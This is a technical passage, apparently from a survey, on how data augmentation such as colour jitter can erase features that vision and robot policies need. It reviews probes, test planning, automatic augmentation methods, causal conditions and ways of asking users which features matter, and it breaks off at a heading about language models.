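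When cropping lowers accuracy on one class, the cause is often the crops of another class. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Earlier researchers had switched off cropping for the harmed classes, such as wheels, but that lowered accuracy on the 50 harmed classes to 43.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false predictions, such as cars. This raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 56.3% and lowered the overall average by only 0.1 points. They chose the classes and crop sizes using the same images they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

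The same could happen with colours. If augmentation shifts red objects toward orange and keeps the label "red", the model will start calling orange objects red, even if images of orange objects are not augmented. In a separate test, mild colour jitter raised average ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points, but many classes lost accuracy. The new confusions often involved classes that differ in colour or texture. Kirichenko and colleagues advise training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting false detections as well as misses.

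### Reading the feature from inside the model

Behavioural tests show that a feature has no effect, but not where it was lost. A probe can help find where. It is a small classifier trained to predict the feature from a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. For the two balls, a researcher would record the activations for many scenes, train the probe to predict whether the red ball is on the left, and test it on new scenes.

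Accuracy near 50% means that the layer has lost the information or holds it in a form too complicated for the probe. High accuracy means that the layer has the information, as long as the probe can't infer the answer from something else in the scenes, such as the lighting. A probe of an early layer could find colour that never reaches the output, because colour and saturation fade in the deeper layers of contrastively trained networks, as Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) report in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*.

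A model can also keep a feature through every layer without using it to make its prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that can run backwards, so it loses no information about its input. It classifies ImageNet photographs using only 1,000 of its final numbers. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.

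In a simpler experiment, a network of this type had to tell whether points lay on a small sphere or a large one, and it classified every ordinary point correctly. Yet the researchers could move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained afterwards as a probe on the numbers that the network's decision ignored, classified the moved points correctly, which showed that the network still held the missing information. The researchers attribute this to ordinary training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

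For Watanabe and colleagues' robot, a probe on the output of the frozen image encoder would give identical results for every version of the policy, yet only some versions chose the right ball more often than chance. To test whether a robot uses the information a probe can detect, a researcher could edit the activations until the probe's output indicates the opposite arrangement, then check whether the robot reaches for the other ball.

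Jiang and colleagues measured sensitivity to appearance without training a probe. They took four moments from a demonstration of each task, drew each one in its original appearance and three altered ones, and compared the encoder's outputs. Their invariance ratio is

$$\frac{\text{mean distance between appearances of the same state}}{\text{mean distance between states with the same appearance}}$$

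A ratio near zero means that changing the appearance hardly moves the encoder's output compared with moving the robot and the objects. Their main policy gave these values:

| Training | Ratio when surroundings change | Ratio when the target's colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Random surroundings, same in both cameras | 0.036 | 0.157 |
| Random surroundings, different in each camera | 0.042 | 0.160 |
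| Recoloured target, same in both cameras | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Recoloured target, different in each camera | 0.036 | 0.048 |

Randomizing the surroundings made the encoder much less sensitive to them but left most of its sensitivity to the target's colour. That sensitivity dropped to 0.048 only when training recoloured the target. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to identify which invariance an augmentation has produced, without robot trials.

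The colour ratio does not show whether the invariance is harmful. The two groups of policies with a colour ratio of 0.048 succeeded in 82.6% and 84.4% of trials, about as often as the two groups trained with random surroundings (82.9% and 83.5%), but none of the tasks depended on colour. A low ratio also doesn't prove that colour is gone. Swapping a red ball and a blue one changes far fewer pixels than moving the arm, so even an encoder that represents colour well could have a low ratio, and later layers can amplify a small difference. The ratio can also fall because the distance between states has grown. Jiang and colleagues measured one training run per task and warn against comparing ratios between different types of policy, whose activations have different scales.

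### A test plan for the red and blue balls

To test whether colour jitter has damaged a robot's ability to choose the named ball, a designer first trains the policy with and without jitter on the same demonstrations, three times each with different random seeds. The repeats matter because training runs can differ widely. When Jiang and colleagues retrained one set of policies, average success rose by 5.7 points, but on one task it rose by 32.5. They had also changed the rendering software, which may explain part of the difference. Extra trials with a single trained policy would not reveal variation between training runs.

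In Watanabe and colleagues' experiment, two balls can be placed in the four positions in 12 ways. Giving both instructions for each arrangement makes 24 trials per trained policy, or 72 for each version. The tester runs the trials in random order and records which ball the gripper approaches first, which one it grasps and whether it delivers that ball. A robot that always takes the red ball, or always the one further left, chooses correctly in exactly half the trials.

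To tell a version that chooses correctly with probability $p_1$ from one that does so with probability $p_2$, the standard approximation for the number of choices needed from each is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and $z$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference or 1.28 for a 90% chance. For 50% and 80%, the numerator is $(1.32 + 0.54)^2 = 3.46$ at the lower setting, and dividing by $0.3^2$ gives 38.4, which rounds up to 39 choices.

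| Correct choices with and without jitter | Choices per version, 80% chance of detection | Choices per version, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 52 |
| 65% and 80% | 138 | 185 |
| 70% and 80% | 294 | 392 |

An exact test is safer with samples this small. To distinguish 50% from 80%, it needs about six more choices per version, for a total of 45 at 80% power or 58 at 90% power. Some trials also end without a choice, as 15 of the 80 trials without jitter did in Watanabe and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, 72 trials yield about 58 choices, so the plan would detect a fall from 80% to 50% about nine times in ten. This calculation treats the three training runs as interchangeable, so the designer should also look at each run separately.

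Twenty choices are enough if the test only needs to check whether a single policy does better than guessing. Getting at least 15 right counts as evidence that it does. A policy that is right 80% of the time passes this test in 80% of attempts, while a guessing policy passes in about 2%.

If the version without jitter also chooses at chance, as π0.5 did, the comparison is uninformative. If only the version with jitter chooses at chance, the designer can retrain it with hue fixed and use probes to find which layers still encode colour. If both versions choose well, the next step is to test a harder pair, such as red and orange.

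Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take hundreds of robot trials. It may be faster to show the policy still images of many arrangements and record which ball its first predicted movements head toward, much as Karim and colleagues counted first turns. This doesn't measure what happens after the robot starts to move, so a smaller set of real trials should confirm that the first movement predicts which ball the robot takes.

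## Methods that choose the augmentation automatically

Testing for an erased feature finds the damage only after training. Several methods try to prevent it by choosing during training which transform to use, which pixels to alter or where a symmetry holds. Most of the signals that guide these choices respond to a loss of colour only if the training data include cases where colour decides the answer, such as an instruction to take the red ball when there is also a blue one.

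### Choosing by return

It is hard to guess which transform suits a task. The Procgen games Ninja and Jumper look alike, but Raileanu and colleagues found that colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. Their method UCB-DrAC treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The options are eight transforms, including crops, flips, greyscale and colour jitter. Before update $t$, the method picks the transform $f$ with the highest value of

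$$Q_t(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

$Q_t(f)$ is the agent's average return after recent updates with $f$. It excludes older returns because the agent keeps improving. $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the method has picked $f$, and $c$ sets how much the method explores. The agent trains for one update with the chosen transform, using the invariance penalty, then plays with its new policy. The method includes the resulting return in $Q$. The second term is larger for transforms the method has picked less often. After 1,000 updates, it is $0.83c$ for a transform picked 10 times and $0.09c$ for one picked 900 times.

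On the full range of levels, UCB-DrAC achieved 139.7% of plain PPO's score, about the same as always using the best transform for each game (138.1%). Picking transforms at random achieved 103.4%, and using crops in every game achieved 132.7%. UCB-DrAC therefore saves a designer from testing every transform separately, with little or no loss in performance.

However, the rule chooses an augmentation using only the return on training levels. Suppose every training scene contains a single ball. Discarding colour then doesn't lower the return, and if colour jitter also helps the policy cope with changes in lighting, it earns the highest return. The rule will settle on colour jitter no matter how long training lasts, even if the robot must later choose between two balls by colour.

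Adding a few two-ball scenes may not be enough. Let $p$ be the share of training episodes that require colour. Suppose jitter lowers the success rate by $L$ in those episodes and raises it by $g$ in the others, compared with a harmless alternative. Jitter still has the higher average return whenever

$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}$$

For example, if $L$ is 30 percentage points and $g$ is 5, the rule selects jitter unless at least one episode in seven requires colour. If the return comes from a colour-blind reward model, the rule would not penalise jitter even if every training scene contained two balls.

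The rule can also attribute a low return to the wrong augmentation, because one update changes a policy only slightly. The return after a crop, for example, partly reflects damage from earlier jitter. All eight options alter the image, so the method can't leave it unchanged, although a designer could easily add that option.

*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) gives a rule that a designer can apply by hand, which is to find the kind of visual change a model handles worst and choose the augmentation that most resembles it. Grooten and Vanschoren trained two vision-language-action models further with PPO and tested them under changes of texture, lighting, layout, camera position and image noise. π0.5 was weakest on noise, and blending its training images with unrelated photographs raised its average success rate from 73.9% to 81.7%.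 GR00T N1.5 was weakest on camera position, and random shifts raised its average from 66.0% to 76.0%, while blending left it unchanged. They trained each version only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs. All five kinds of change leave the correct action the same or require only a different movement toward the same target, so a designer following this rule would not detect a loss of colour either.

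Grooten and Vanschoren's method may still limit the damage, because it gives altered images only to the critic. When the actor also received them, success fell to 11% or less. A colour-blind critic would give the actor worse estimates of each action's value, but the recorded rewards would still differ between the red ball and the blue one.

*ActiveAugment* (2026), a method for supervised learning, selects altered images during training by how informative they are for the model's prediction and how far they shift its internal representation. Neither score shows whether the label is still correct. If a model uses colour, an image in which the red ball has turned blue could score highly on both.

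### Sparing the pixels a policy responds to

A method can also apply a strong transform to only part of the image. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, present Task-aware Lipschitz Data Augmentation (TLDA), which leaves unchanged the pixels that most affect the policy's actions. To find them, it blurs a small patch around pixel $(i,j)$ of the image $o$ and measures

$$K_{ij} = \frac{D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_{ij}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)}{d(o_{ij}, o)}$$

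where $o_{ij}$ is the image with the blurred patch, $D$ is the change in the policy's output and $d$ is the change in the image. TLDA keeps the original pixels wherever $K_{ij}$ is at least its average over the image, and uses the altered pixels elsewhere. It repeats the calculation at every update, testing only every fifth pixel to save time.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a red brick. When the platform changed colour, TLDA scored 89, compared with 24 for SVEA, which alters the whole image, and 0.8 for DrQ, which only shifts it. Scores varied widely between runs (the spread was 40 for TLDA and 25 for SVEA). In a separate comparison, keeping random patches instead of sensitive ones hurt learning on some tasks, so the choice of pixels seems to matter. However, the arm never had to choose between bricks of different colours.

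Blurring is a poor test of whether a policy relies on colour. Blurring the middle of an evenly red ball leaves it red, so the policy's output hardly changes even if it depends on the redness. Blurring the ball's edge will usually change the output more, and in an 84-pixel image a small ball may be mostly edge. Shifting the hue of each patch would measure reliance on colour more directly.

Early in training, before the policy has learned which pixels matter, TLDA may apply a hue shift to the balls. The shift makes colour less useful, so the policy is less likely to learn to respond to it, and TLDA would then keep applying the shift to them. TLDA has some protection against this cycle because it also trains the critic on unaltered images, with equal weight.

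*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the same difficulty for a method that hides the pixels its value estimate appears to ignore. The first masks are likely to hide pixels scattered at random across the image, so they don't consistently hide the important ones, and the agent can still learn useful features. The masks improve as it learns. This argument is reasonable if the reward depends on colour, but otherwise the agent has no reason to learn that colour matters. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes its masks from the value estimate, so it depends on the same condition.

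TLDA has an advantage over choosing by return because it can preserve colour even when no training task requires it. If every training scene contains a single ball, the policy still has to find it, so it probably responds to the ball's pixels. TLDA then leaves those pixels, including their colour, unchanged. The policy won't learn what "red" means from this, but the augmentation won't train it to ignore red.

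### Marking the task region by hand

*Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents DRAIL, a method for robots that handle crops. Before the policy has learned anything, a person marks the important region in the first frame of each demonstration, and software tracks it through the remaining frames. DRAIL then covers the background with random fractal patterns and changes the marked region in ways the designer has chosen for the task.

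The robot learned from 40 demonstrations with red artificial tomatoes, which the designers recoloured orange or yellow-green in the training data. It then had to pick orange and yellow tomatoes among unfamiliar objects, and succeeded in all 20 trials. Without the background patterns it succeeded in 16 trials, and without the recolouring it succeeded in none.

Recolouring was correct here because the robot had to pick tomatoes of every colour. If it had to pick only ripe ones, the same augmentation would teach it to pick unripe fruit. The marking shows which part of the image matters, but the designer still has to decide which properties of that part matter. The large gain was also measured on a test whose new colours were the same as, or close to, the augmented ones.

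*RoboAug* (2026) avoids the decision about colour by altering only the parts of the scene outside a region that a person marks. It defines this region as the robot arm and everything needed to determine the demonstrated action, including containers and obstacles. If the instruction is "pick up the red ball" and the scene also contains a blue ball, the region should include both. If the person marked only the red ball, the augmentation could turn the blue one red, and the image would show two red balls with a movement toward only one of them.

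### Keeping a separate space for each augmentation

In the methods above, an augmentation either leaves a feature unchanged or encourages the model to ignore it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, do both at once in different parts of the model. Their example is an encoder that must distinguish red cars from yellow ones in one task and ignore colour in another.

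Leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC) maps a shared encoder's output into several embedding spaces. It trains one space to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others to stay sensitive to one augmentation while becoming invariant to the rest.

To train the colour-sensitive space, the method makes a view $q$ of a photograph and a second view $k_c$ with the same colour change but, for example, a different rotation. It also makes views $k_j$ of the same photograph with other colour changes. The loss is

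$$-\log \frac{e^{q\cdot k_c/T}}{e^{q\cdot k_c/T} + \sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/T} + \sum_{k^-} e^{q\cdot k^-/T}}$$

where $k^-$ are views of other photographs and $T$ is a constant that scales the similarities. Unlike in ordinary contrastive learning, views of the same photograph with different colours count as mismatches, so the encoder has to keep some information about colour to tell them apart.

Xiao and colleagues measured the benefit most directly with rotation. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to identify which of four orientations an image was in, a task where guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy was 61.1% for an encoder trained without rotated images, 43.3% when ordinary contrastive training included them, and 65.2% with LooC.

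The evidence for colour is less direct. The red and yellow cars were only an illustration. On photographs of 1,010 species, a classifier using only the fully invariant space was 38.5% accurate, and adding the colour-sensitive space raised this to 42.9%. But adding the rotation-sensitive space instead gave 41.4%, and adding the texture-sensitive one gave 43.0%, so some of the gain may come from having more features.

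This method does not need a task in which colour matters, because the colour change applied to each view is already known. However, the information it preserves may not be what a robot needs. An overall tint is enough to tell two recoloured versions of a photograph apart, but it does not show which of two balls is red.

Keeping a feature also lets a later model rely on it when it should not. Adding the texture-sensitive space lowered accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 48.0% to 44.1%, apparently because the classifier relied too heavily on texture.

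More recent work also separates the two kinds of information. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) splits the encoder's output into an invariant part and a part that has to help reconstruct transformed images. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains several small networks and learns how much each should contribute to the invariant and the transformation-sensitive features. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a reason to separate them, since requiring equivariance in later layers, close to the output trained for invariance, made the features more equivariant but lowered ImageNet classification accuracy.

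### Dropping a symmetry where it fails

A symmetry can hold in most situations and fail in a few. Chang and colleagues keep it where it holds by learning a gate $\lambda(s,a)$, which is 0 where the agent should use the symmetry and 1 where it should not. The agent's estimate of future reward is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\lambda(s,a))\,Q_E(s,a) + \lambda(s,a)\,Q_N(s,a)$$

where $Q_E$ comes from a network with the symmetry built in and $Q_N$ from an unconstrained one. If the gate is 1 everywhere the symmetry fails, the bound on the value gap falls to zero.

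The agent has no list of failures to learn from, so it trains two more networks to predict the next state. One has the symmetry built in ($P_E$) and the other does not ($P_N$). Where the symmetry holds, both can be right. Where it fails, the symmetric one has to average over situations that differ, and the predictions diverge. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, stores what happened and trains both predictors on its stored experience.
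2. For each stored state and action, it calculates the disagreement $d(s,a) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P_N(s' \mid s,a) - P_E(s' \mid s,a)|$.
3. It labels the symmetry as broken wherever $d$ exceeds $\mu + \kappa\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of $d$, smoothed over time, and $\kappa$ is a setting.
4. The gate learns to predict these labels, and the agent updates its value estimates and policy using the gate.

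A similar gate for the policy depends only on the state and tends towards 1 if the symmetry fails for any action in that state. In tasks with continuous states, $d$ is the squared difference between the two predicted movements.

In the grid world, the gated agent matched the strictly symmetric one when there were no obstacles. It outperformed all the other methods once obstacles broke the symmetry, and its lead grew with the number of obstacles. It also did best in a version where half the obstacles no longer blocked the agent but subtracted 0.5 points when it crossed them. For this version, Chang and colleagues added reward predictions to both networks and included the difference between these predictions in $d$.

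In tests on two simulated robot arms, the gated and strictly symmetric methods performed about equally well when the arm only had to reach a position. When it also had to match an orientation, strictly symmetric training became unstable or collapsed, while the gated method remained stable and earned the highest return. In a swimming task with almost exact symmetry, however, the strictly symmetric agent ended slightly ahead of the gated one.

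The designer still needs to know roughly how common the exceptions are. A four-legged walking robot learned best with $\kappa$ above zero, a setting that labels few cases as broken, while the simpler arm task needed $\kappa$ below zero.

Predicting the next state would not reveal the problem with the red and blue balls, because reaching left picks up the left ball whatever its colour. Both predictors can be right, so the gate stays at 0. Predicting rewards would reveal it, because only the unconstrained network can predict different rewards for the two balls. But Chang and colleagues used reward predictions only in the grid world. All their experiments gave the agent coordinates and joint measurements instead of images, and they leave vision for future work.

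*MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) works with images. The designer names a symmetry, such as rotation about a vertical axis, and the method learns from recorded experience how to change both the image and the action. A second network tries to tell the transformed records from real ones, and each record includes the reward. Using the learned transforms raised average success on four simulated tasks from 80.5% to 85.1%. Liu and colleagues tested only rotations. If the method were applied to a colour swap, the second network should be able to identify a record of a blue ball earning the reward for a red one as false, provided that the real data included blue balls and their rewards.

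### Whether the training data can reveal the mistake

The table shows what each method would do if colour never decided the answer in training.

| Method | What it relies on | Result if no training case requires colour |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | Return during training | Colour jitter costs nothing and may be chosen |
| TLDA | The policy's response to blurred patches | A ball keeps its colour if the policy responds to it for another reason |
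| DRAIL | A person's marking and choice of changes | Depends on that person's judgement |
| LooC | The known settings of each augmentation | Some colour information survives, but a later policy has no reason to use it |
| Chang and colleagues' gate | Disagreement between two predictors | The predictors agree, so the symmetry stays |

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that two models can fit the same correct training labels equally well even if one keeps colour information and the other discards it. The researchers added a colour histogram to a trained model's internal representation and had the final layer ignore it. The representation became more sensitive to colour jitter, but every prediction stayed the same.

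If the data lack such cases, a designer can create them. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) makes two altered versions of each camera image while training a vision-language-action model. The first removes distractors and changes the background, and training pulls the policy's action probabilities on this version toward its probabilities on the original. The second moves the target object, and training pushes the probabilities apart. The second penalty only requires the policy to respond differently, not correctly, so the policy still needs the reward to learn where to reach.

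*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) applies the same distinction to an already trained policy. Some of its edits should change the robot's behaviour, such as swapping the target object or changing the destination. Either approach could include swapping the colours of the two balls, but someone would have to think of it. *What to Ignore, What to React* creates its contrasting images by changing only the target's position and orientation, which gives the policy no new reason to use colour.

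## How far to trust a designer's assumption about what is irrelevant

A designer who shifts the hue of training images but keeps their targets assumes that hue will never change the right answer in any task the model will face. The designer can check this assumption only on tasks that already exist. Suppose the test tasks are to pick up a ball, a cup and a sponge, with one of each on the table. The right object never depends on colour, so the assumption holds in every test. If the owner later buys a second ball and asks for the red one, the assumption fails, even though the robot, lighting and table have not changed.

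An assumption that a feature is irrelevant can also be true for one person and false for another. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks a robot for "my mug". The robot has trained only on ceramic and metal mugs, and this one is glass. If the user treats all mugs alike, material is irrelevant and the designer can reuse the recorded actions. But another user might consider a glass one a cup, and then material determines whether it is the right object. The designer can't tell from the image which kind of user gave the instruction.

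Even a whole object can be irrelevant to one instruction and essential to another. *IA-VLA* (2025) discusses an earlier system that paints out irrelevant objects so they don't distract a policy, and points out that duplicates of the target can be critical cues for finding it. If the instruction is to take the middle of three identical cups, the policy needs to see the other two to know which cup is in the middle.

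### A causal condition

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out when a designer's assumption that a feature is irrelevant would be true. Their example is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, partly because room lighting differed. They call lighting a spurious factor because it affects the image and can be correlated with the disease without causing it, for instance if staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight.

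Let $X(z)$ be the image that would have resulted if the spurious factor had the value $z$. A transform $t$ is label-preserving if, for every such image, there is some value $z'$ with

$$t(X(z)) = X(z')$$

The transform may do only what a change in the spurious factor could have done. If that factor is lighting, the transform may dim the photograph, because a darker room would have had much the same effect, but it may not paint out a broken blood vessel.

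Suppose a designer's transforms are all label-preserving and together cover every value of the factor. Wang and Veitch prove that if training also forces the model to give the same output for an image and its altered copies, the result is the most accurate predictor that ignores the factor. Simply adding altered images to the training data gives the same predictor if the factor is also "purely spurious":

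$$Y \perp X \mid X_z^{\perp}, Z$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $Z$ is the factor and $X_z^{\perp}$ is the part of the image that the factor does not affect. The condition means that, given $X_z^{\perp}$ and $Z$, the rest of the image adds no information about the answer. It would fail if a leaking blood vessel appeared as a bright spot only in strong light, because the spot would depend on both the disease and the lighting. A network trained on altered images could still use the spot, so its output would still change with the lighting.

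A large hue shift fails the test for label-preserving transforms. Designers use it to imitate changes in lighting, but a shift of 120 degrees turns a red ball green, and no ordinary lamp does that. A pure red ball reflects only red light, so it looks almost black under a pure green lamp. Green paint would make it look green, but would also change whether it is the right ball to pick up. Wang and Veitch give the similar example of a bird whose species may change if its colours do.

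Wang and Veitch's theorem concerns one question with one correct answer per image, but a robot that follows instructions has to answer many such questions. The condition must hold for each of them, and the theorem cannot be used to check this because it takes the causes as given. They also acknowledge that designers can rarely cover every value of a spurious factor, and that networks sometimes memorize the transforms they train on and fail on new ones.

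### What designers know and what their tests miss

Designers often do know the causes. *InfiNoVA* (2026) generates new camera views of recorded demonstrations and keeps the original instructions and actions. Physics supports keeping them, because moving a camera does not move the ball or the gripper. The recorded action stays correct if it is expressed relative to the robot and the instruction doesn't depend on the camera's viewpoint, as "the cup on the left" might. *InfiNoVA* also aims to make policies rely less on the colour of the tabletop. The assumption that this colour is irrelevant rests on what people usually ask for, and an instruction to put a plate on the white table would break it.

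A designer who assumes nothing needs more data. A robot could learn from demonstrations alone that lighting is irrelevant, but only if someone recorded them under many kinds of lighting. Without such data or augmentation, performance can fall sharply. Grooten and Vanschoren cite earlier tests on LIBERO-Plus in which modest changes in lighting or background cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. In their own experiments, blending training images with unrelated photographs helped even when the scene had not changed, raising π0.5's success rate on its original tasks from 93.2% to 98.0%. Blends that were 90% unrelated photograph still improved its average under visual changes by 2.7 points.

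The main argument against trusting a designer's assumption is that discarding a relevant feature is harder to detect than keeping an irrelevant one. If the designer keeps an irrelevant feature, the robot fails when that feature changes, and an ordinary robustness test reveals the problem. If the designer discards a relevant feature, the robot fails only when an instruction depends on that feature, and a learned reward model that ignores the same feature can hide even that failure. More testing doesn't necessarily help, because the designer or the makers of a benchmark choose the test tasks, often under the same assumption.

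### When wide colour jitter pays

Suppose wide colour jitter raises a robot's success rate by 10 percentage points on tasks where colour is irrelevant and lowers it by 30 points on tasks that depend on colour. The break-even rule for UCB-DrAC's choice of transform applies here too, with all future tasks in place of training episodes. The jitter raises the average success rate only if the share $p$ of tasks that depend on colour is below $10/(10+30)$, or one quarter.

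These figures are illustrative. Watanabe and colleagues measured the 30-point loss with two balls, and the 10-point gain is the difference between 27 and 31 successes in 40 trials with one ball. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −9 to +29 points, so there may be no gain. The interval for the loss runs from about 16 to 44 points. The break-even share could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 65%.

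The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. If the extra failures on colour tasks come from fetching the wrong object, and that is three times as bad as a missed grasp, the loss counts as 90 points and the break-even share falls to 10%. It could be even lower for a robot that fetches medicine.

A designer may be able to avoid this trade with a narrower transform. Jitter that left hue unchanged gave higher success rates than no jitter on both kinds of task, although the difference with one ball was again within the error. If that result holds up, the designer does not need to estimate a break-even share.

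Otherwise the designer needs to know $p$, but can't take a random sample of future tasks to estimate it, because those tasks don't exist yet. If the test tasks were such a sample, the chance that none of $n$ tests depended on colour would be $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one quarter and 11 tests, that chance would be 4%, so 11 colour-free tasks would be fair evidence that $p$ is below the break-even share.

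### Treating the assumption as evidence

People who write reward functions by hand face a similar problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and to favor dirt paths over grass. Alice doesn't think of lava, so her reward function includes no penalty for it. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may drive straight through lava.

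Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They model the probability that she would write a reward with weights $\tilde w$ when her true reward has weights $w^*$ as

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

where $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ records the terrain that a path $\xi$ crosses, and $\beta$ sets how good a designer Alice is. The average is over the paths that the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. The model expresses the idea that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind.

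Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava, and heavy penalties remain as plausible as before. The robot finds each path's lowest score under the plausible rewards and chooses the path where that score is highest, which keeps it off the lava. In simulated tests with lava on 5% of the ground, robots using this method crossed it less often than robots that took the reward literally.

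Suppose a designer trains a model with hue jitter, and we initially think it equally likely that colour matters to the task and that it doesn't. If the designer tested only scenes with one ball, the jitter would have looked equally good in both cases, so the decision to use it leaves the probability that colour is irrelevant at 50%. Now suppose the designer also tested scenes with a red and a blue ball, and would have kept the jitter with a probability of 90% if colour was irrelevant and 10% if it mattered. Keeping it then raises the probability that colour is irrelevant to 90%. Anyone who reuses the model therefore needs a record of the test scenes as well as the augmentation settings.

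The analogy no longer holds once training has removed the feature. A robot can be cautious about lava only if it can distinguish lava from dirt, and a colour-blind policy cannot be unsure which of two balls to take if it treats them as the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that even converting the observations into labels made their method work less well. After a classifier labelled all ground as dirt, grass or target, the method had to infer a linear reward from paths planned on those labels, which was harder because the labels are a non-linear function of the observations.

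The method also needs at least one of its candidate rewards to approximate the true reward reasonably well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear rewards and warn that these would probably be inadequate if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue values. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of possible rewards for which Bayesian inference is feasible, but a larger set does not restore information the robot has lost.

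Another difference is that Alice chose her reward to suit her training environment, while many augmentations are library defaults that nobody chose for the task. The automatic mirror flips in video-classification code, for example, are little evidence of what its users wanted. Finally, caution can make a robot miss good outcomes. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using this kind of uncertainty well.

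### Asking the people who use the robot

The method in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* asks the user which properties of a scene are irrelevant. When a robot fails, the user demonstrates the correct behaviour once. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene, such as a different colour or shape, that would have made the robot act as the user did. It shows the user the changed scene and asks whether the changed property should matter. If the user says no, the program copies the demonstration with other values of that property and trains the policy on the copies. It does not vary properties that the user says should matter.

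Peng and colleagues tested the questions on 20 people, who gave 240 responses about 12 tasks in three simulated environments. The counterfactual scenes made people significantly better at identifying what had caused a failure, especially in the environment with the most properties (29 shapes and 81 colours and textures). When the changed property mattered to the task, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected the change 79% of the time. Following their answers in the other 21% of cases would have introduced a harmful invariance to a property the task depended on.

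People did worse without counterfactual scenes. In a pilot study, five participants tried to select the relevant properties from a list, and none did better than chance. Two selected too many because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. For "put it on the blue pan", for example, they marked the colour of the goal but not its shape, because they didn't imagine scenes with another blue object. A designer who tests with only one ball makes the same mistake. Five people are too few for a precise estimate.

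The method needs a demonstration for each failure, an image editor that can change one property at a time, and a list of properties to search. Users can mark colour as irrelevant but can't specify that blue and green are acceptable and red is not. The search also looks for changes that alter the robot's behaviour, so it can find a property that the robot wrongly relies on but not one that it wrongly ignores. If jitter has already made a policy insensitive to colour, changing the balls' colours has no effect on its actions, and the program will never prompt the user about colour.

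Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, avoid asking people to name features at all. In ordinary contrastive learning, two images count as similar because the designer made both from the same original. *SIRL* shows a person three robot movements and asks which two are most alike. It then trains an encoder to minimize

$$\max\left(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\ 0\right)$$

where $A$ and $P$ are the two movements the person chose, $N$ is the remaining one, and $d$ is the squared distance between the encoder's outputs. The loss is zero once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least the margin $\alpha$.

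Ten people each answered 100 of these questions about a simulated arm moving near a table and a laptop. An encoder trained on all 1,000 answers predicted the arm's distances from the table and the laptop about twice as well as a network with random weights. The encoder also made each person's preferences easier to learn, even when the researchers left that person's similarity answers out of its training. A random network is a weak baseline, although in simulation it often did better than encoders trained on preference comparisons. In the more complex of two simulated tasks, encoders trained on similarity answers beat the random network only when they had more than 100 answers.

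The researchers had told participants about the two relevant features beforehand, so the study shows that people can convey known features through similarity judgements, but not that their judgements cover every feature that matters. Some participants also struggled when both features changed at once. For example, a person might be asked to compare three movements: lifting a red ball high, lifting a blue ball high and dragging a red ball across the table. Many people would pair the two lifts unless they had in mind a task where colour matters, and training on that answer would move red and blue closer together.

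### Asking a language model

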